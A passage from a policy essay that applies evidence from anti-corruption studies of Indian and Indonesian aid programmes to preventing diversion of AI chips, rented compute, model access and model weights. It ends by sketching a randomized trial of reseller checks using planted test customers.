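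Under American law, Nvidia and the server builders aren't liable when a reseller diverts chips unless they know about it, though they may not deliberately avoid finding out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a register that would assign responsibility for a diverted chip to its last recorded holder. Each firm would then have a reason to choose its customers carefully, much as Jharkhand's dealers had a reason to account for grain once the state began deducting it.

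Richer distributors can pay larger bribes. The ration dealer who kept 360 kg a month had about 7,200 rupees to share with an inspector. Even a 5% profit on the $510 million in the server case would have given the accused $25.5 million. A government can outbid the ration dealer with a modest bonus for honest inspectors, but it will struggle to outbid a large chip smuggler. The buyer of model weights may be a state, which is hardly limited by money.

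### Which findings should transfer

| Finding from aid programmes | Chips | Rented compute | Model access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks do little when few recipients are false | Probably | For large customers | Less likely to apply | Yes |
| Reconciliation helps if someone enforces it | With physical checks | Yes | Yes, if the developer keeps the logs | No |
| Informed recipients lose less | Only firms whose names others misuse | Honest customers | Honest account holders | No |
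| Independent inspectors report more honestly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Bypassing the distributor reduces diversion | By renting instead of selling | Yes | Yes | By keeping the file in one place |

Identity checks worked much better in Andhra Pradesh, where false claims were common, than in Jharkhand, where invented households were rare. A provider should therefore estimate how many of its customers are fake before it pays for stricter checks. Model access probably resembles Andhra Pradesh, since one person can easily open many accounts. A buyer of servers needs premises and someone to accept delivery, so a dishonest buyer is more likely to be a real company lying about the purchase. Identity checks would probably add little to the protection of weights, because the employer already knows who its engineers are.

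The harm to honest recipients is likely to carry over too, because an independent researcher without a registered company is in much the same position as a Jharkhand household without a linked Aadhaar number.

Reconciliation should work better for rented compute than it did for grain, because the provider doesn't need the customer's signature to know how many hours it supplied. But it still depends on enforcement. Jharkhand's officials excused dealers from much of what the formula required, and a provider that earns money from a reseller's sales may be just as lenient.

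For chips, the closest equivalent is a random return request, one of several methods Avellar and Grunewald propose. The Bureau of Industry and Security would pick serial numbers from a register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If 5% of an owner's chips are missing, 60 requests have about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). An owner of 10,000 chips might replace about 45 in a normal year, judging by the 0.45% replacement rate at an American supercomputing centre. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective, but nobody has tested it. Embassy staff would have to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers.

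Muralidharan and colleagues' case for forgiving old losses is weaker for chips. Grain that a dealer sold last year is gone, so trying to recover the loss mostly hurts his customers. Missing chips may still be running for a forbidden customer, and an amnesty would let that continue. It makes more sense to forgive clerical mistakes that an owner can explain.

Informing recipients worked in Indonesia because villagers wanted their rice. Monthly statements sent directly to cloud customers could help the short-changed university in the same way. A chip seller could also write to the buyer at its officially registered address, in case someone else is using the firm's name. Neither measure would help if the customer is part of the scheme. With model weights, no outsider is expecting a delivery, so there is nobody to inform.

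Giving buyers a choice of supplier, an idea from food programmes, could backfire with AI compute. Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that letting households collect food from any shop would strengthen their bargaining position, because a dealer who cheats them would lose their business. But a buyer who is barred from compute can also go elsewhere after a refusal, and competition then favours the least careful reseller. Resellers could share lists of refused customers, though one firm's mistake could then spread to all of them.

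Of the findings from these programmes, those on auditors in Gujarat have the strongest case for applying to AI, because the trial measured false reports that both the auditor and the audited factory wanted. A prominent proposal for chips, Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, repeats part of the arrangement that failed there. It would require importers to hire private auditors accredited by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Gujarat's factories also hired accredited auditors, who filed false reports in their favour. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns of a similar problem in audits of AI systems, citing precedents in which the audited party compromised auditors by choosing or paying them.

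Private auditors would nevertheless fill a gap in inspection capacity. Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. That is 840 inspections a year. The bureau makes about 1,500 checks a year on all the goods it controls, and has one officer for the whole of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' price. Importers could pay this into a common fund, and the bureau could assign auditors at random and have others recheck some of their work. Even if these changes doubled the cost, it would be 0.01% of the price.

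Government inspectors' work needs rechecking too, because a random schedule is of little use if nobody confirms that the visits happened. Commerce OIG (2026), the Commerce Department's inspector general, reported in May that inspectors hadn't submitted their evidence to supervisors for review. In June, it found that the bureau's managers hadn't ensured that open checks on goods shipped to China and Hong Kong took place.

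Chip inspectors face more elaborate deception than a factory's invented readings. In the server case, prosecutors allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. Random visits to registered sites also can't find chips at unregistered ones. Similarly, nuclear inspectors in Iraq concentrated on particular facilities and missed a secret weapons programme.

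About a fifth of the false reports also remained after Gujarat's reforms. A regulator overseeing hundreds of factories can accept that, but a developer that can't tolerate a single leak of its weights needs other barriers besides randomly chosen approvers.

India's gas reform paid the subsidy directly to households, which removed the distributor's profit from diversion. AI has no subsidy to redirect, because the profit from diversion comes from what a forbidden customer will pay. A provider can still bypass the reseller by opening each account itself and paying the reseller a commission for the introduction. A developer can run a restricted model on its own system instead of a vendor's, and a chip owner can rent out computing time instead of selling the hardware. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping model weights in a closely monitored data centre. Each of these changes removes some insiders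 but gives the remaining ones more power, so the provider's own staff need stricter controls.

### A trial that could settle some of this

A cloud provider could test these arguments on its resellers. Suppose it has 200 and plans to introduce three checks over two years. Its own staff would verify each new customer, it would compare each reseller's ledger with metered usage and send statements to customers, and a randomly chosen employee would have to approve every large allocation. For each check, a separate lottery would pick 100 resellers to start in the first year, and the rest would start in the second. During the first year, the provider could compare the 100 resellers that have a given check with the 100 that don't.

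Outside researchers would then plant test customers. *Military And Dual-Use Technology* (Kutz, 2009) describes similar covert tests by the Government Accountability Office, an investigative agency of the US Congress. The agency invented a company and a person to run it, then tried to acquire 12 items subject to export controls, according to Vote Smart's *hearing of the oversight and investigations subcommittee* (2009). Such items were legal to buy inside the United States, often with only a name and a credit card (Arms Control Association's *GAO Finds Gap in U.S. Export Controls*). The test therefore revealed a gap in the rules, but sellers could fail it without colluding with anyone.

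The cloud trial would need four kinds of test customer:

- An ordinary company buys 1,000 hours and counts how many it receives.
- An honest researcher applies with unusual papers.
- An invented company applies under a false name.
- A customer tells the reseller that it isn't eligible and offers extra money for service.

A test customer can test for collusion only by admitting to the reseller that they are ineligible. Their offer must be realistic, because an enormous one would test resellers with a temptation they never face. The provider would limit what each test account can do, and resellers would agree in their contracts to unannounced tests. The researchers would hide the list of test customers from the provider's staff, since an insider could sell it.

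They would compare the hours in each reseller's ledger with the hours the provider metered and the hours the test customers received. They would also examine a random sample of real accounts, because a fall in total sales wouldn't prove that diversion had fallen. Officials in Jharkhand often presented smaller grain shipments as proof of less leakage, but part of the reduction was food that households no longer received.

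The trial would have to be fairly large. If 20% of resellers would serve the ineligible customer and a good check halved that, one attempt at each of the 200 resellers would give only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference. Four attempts at each would raise that to about 80%, if answers from the same reseller are moderately alike (a correlation of 0.3). The trial should also run for a full year, since Jharkhand's savings had disappeared by the fourth month.

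| View | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Verify the recipient | Direct verification stops the invented companies, and misuse in the sample of real accounts falls as well |
| Check the distributor's accounts | Verification changes little, while ledgers move closer to measured use and stay there all year |
| Split authority | Resellers still agree to serve ineligible customers, but the second approver stops most of them |
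| Limit the checks | Diversion hardly changes, while honest customers with unusual papers face more refusals or longer waits |

If a forbidden customer moves from a reseller with the new check to one without it, the trial will appear to succeed even though total diversion hasn't changed. A cloud provider could limit this by assigning whole regions together, as Jharkhand's lottery did with sub-districts, but it would then need more resellers. Researchers should at least monitor whether suspicious new accounts increase at resellers that don't yet have the check.

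A laboratory could run a smaller version for weights by introducing a second-approver rule in randomly chosen teams. A trusted employee would then ask for access to a decoy file without a good reason, and the researchers would compare how often teams with and without the rule approved the request. This would measure careless approval but not bribery. Actual thefts are too rare to be a useful measure. In the earlier example with 50 employees, a laboratory with no extra safeguard would still have about a 60% chance of going a year without a leak.
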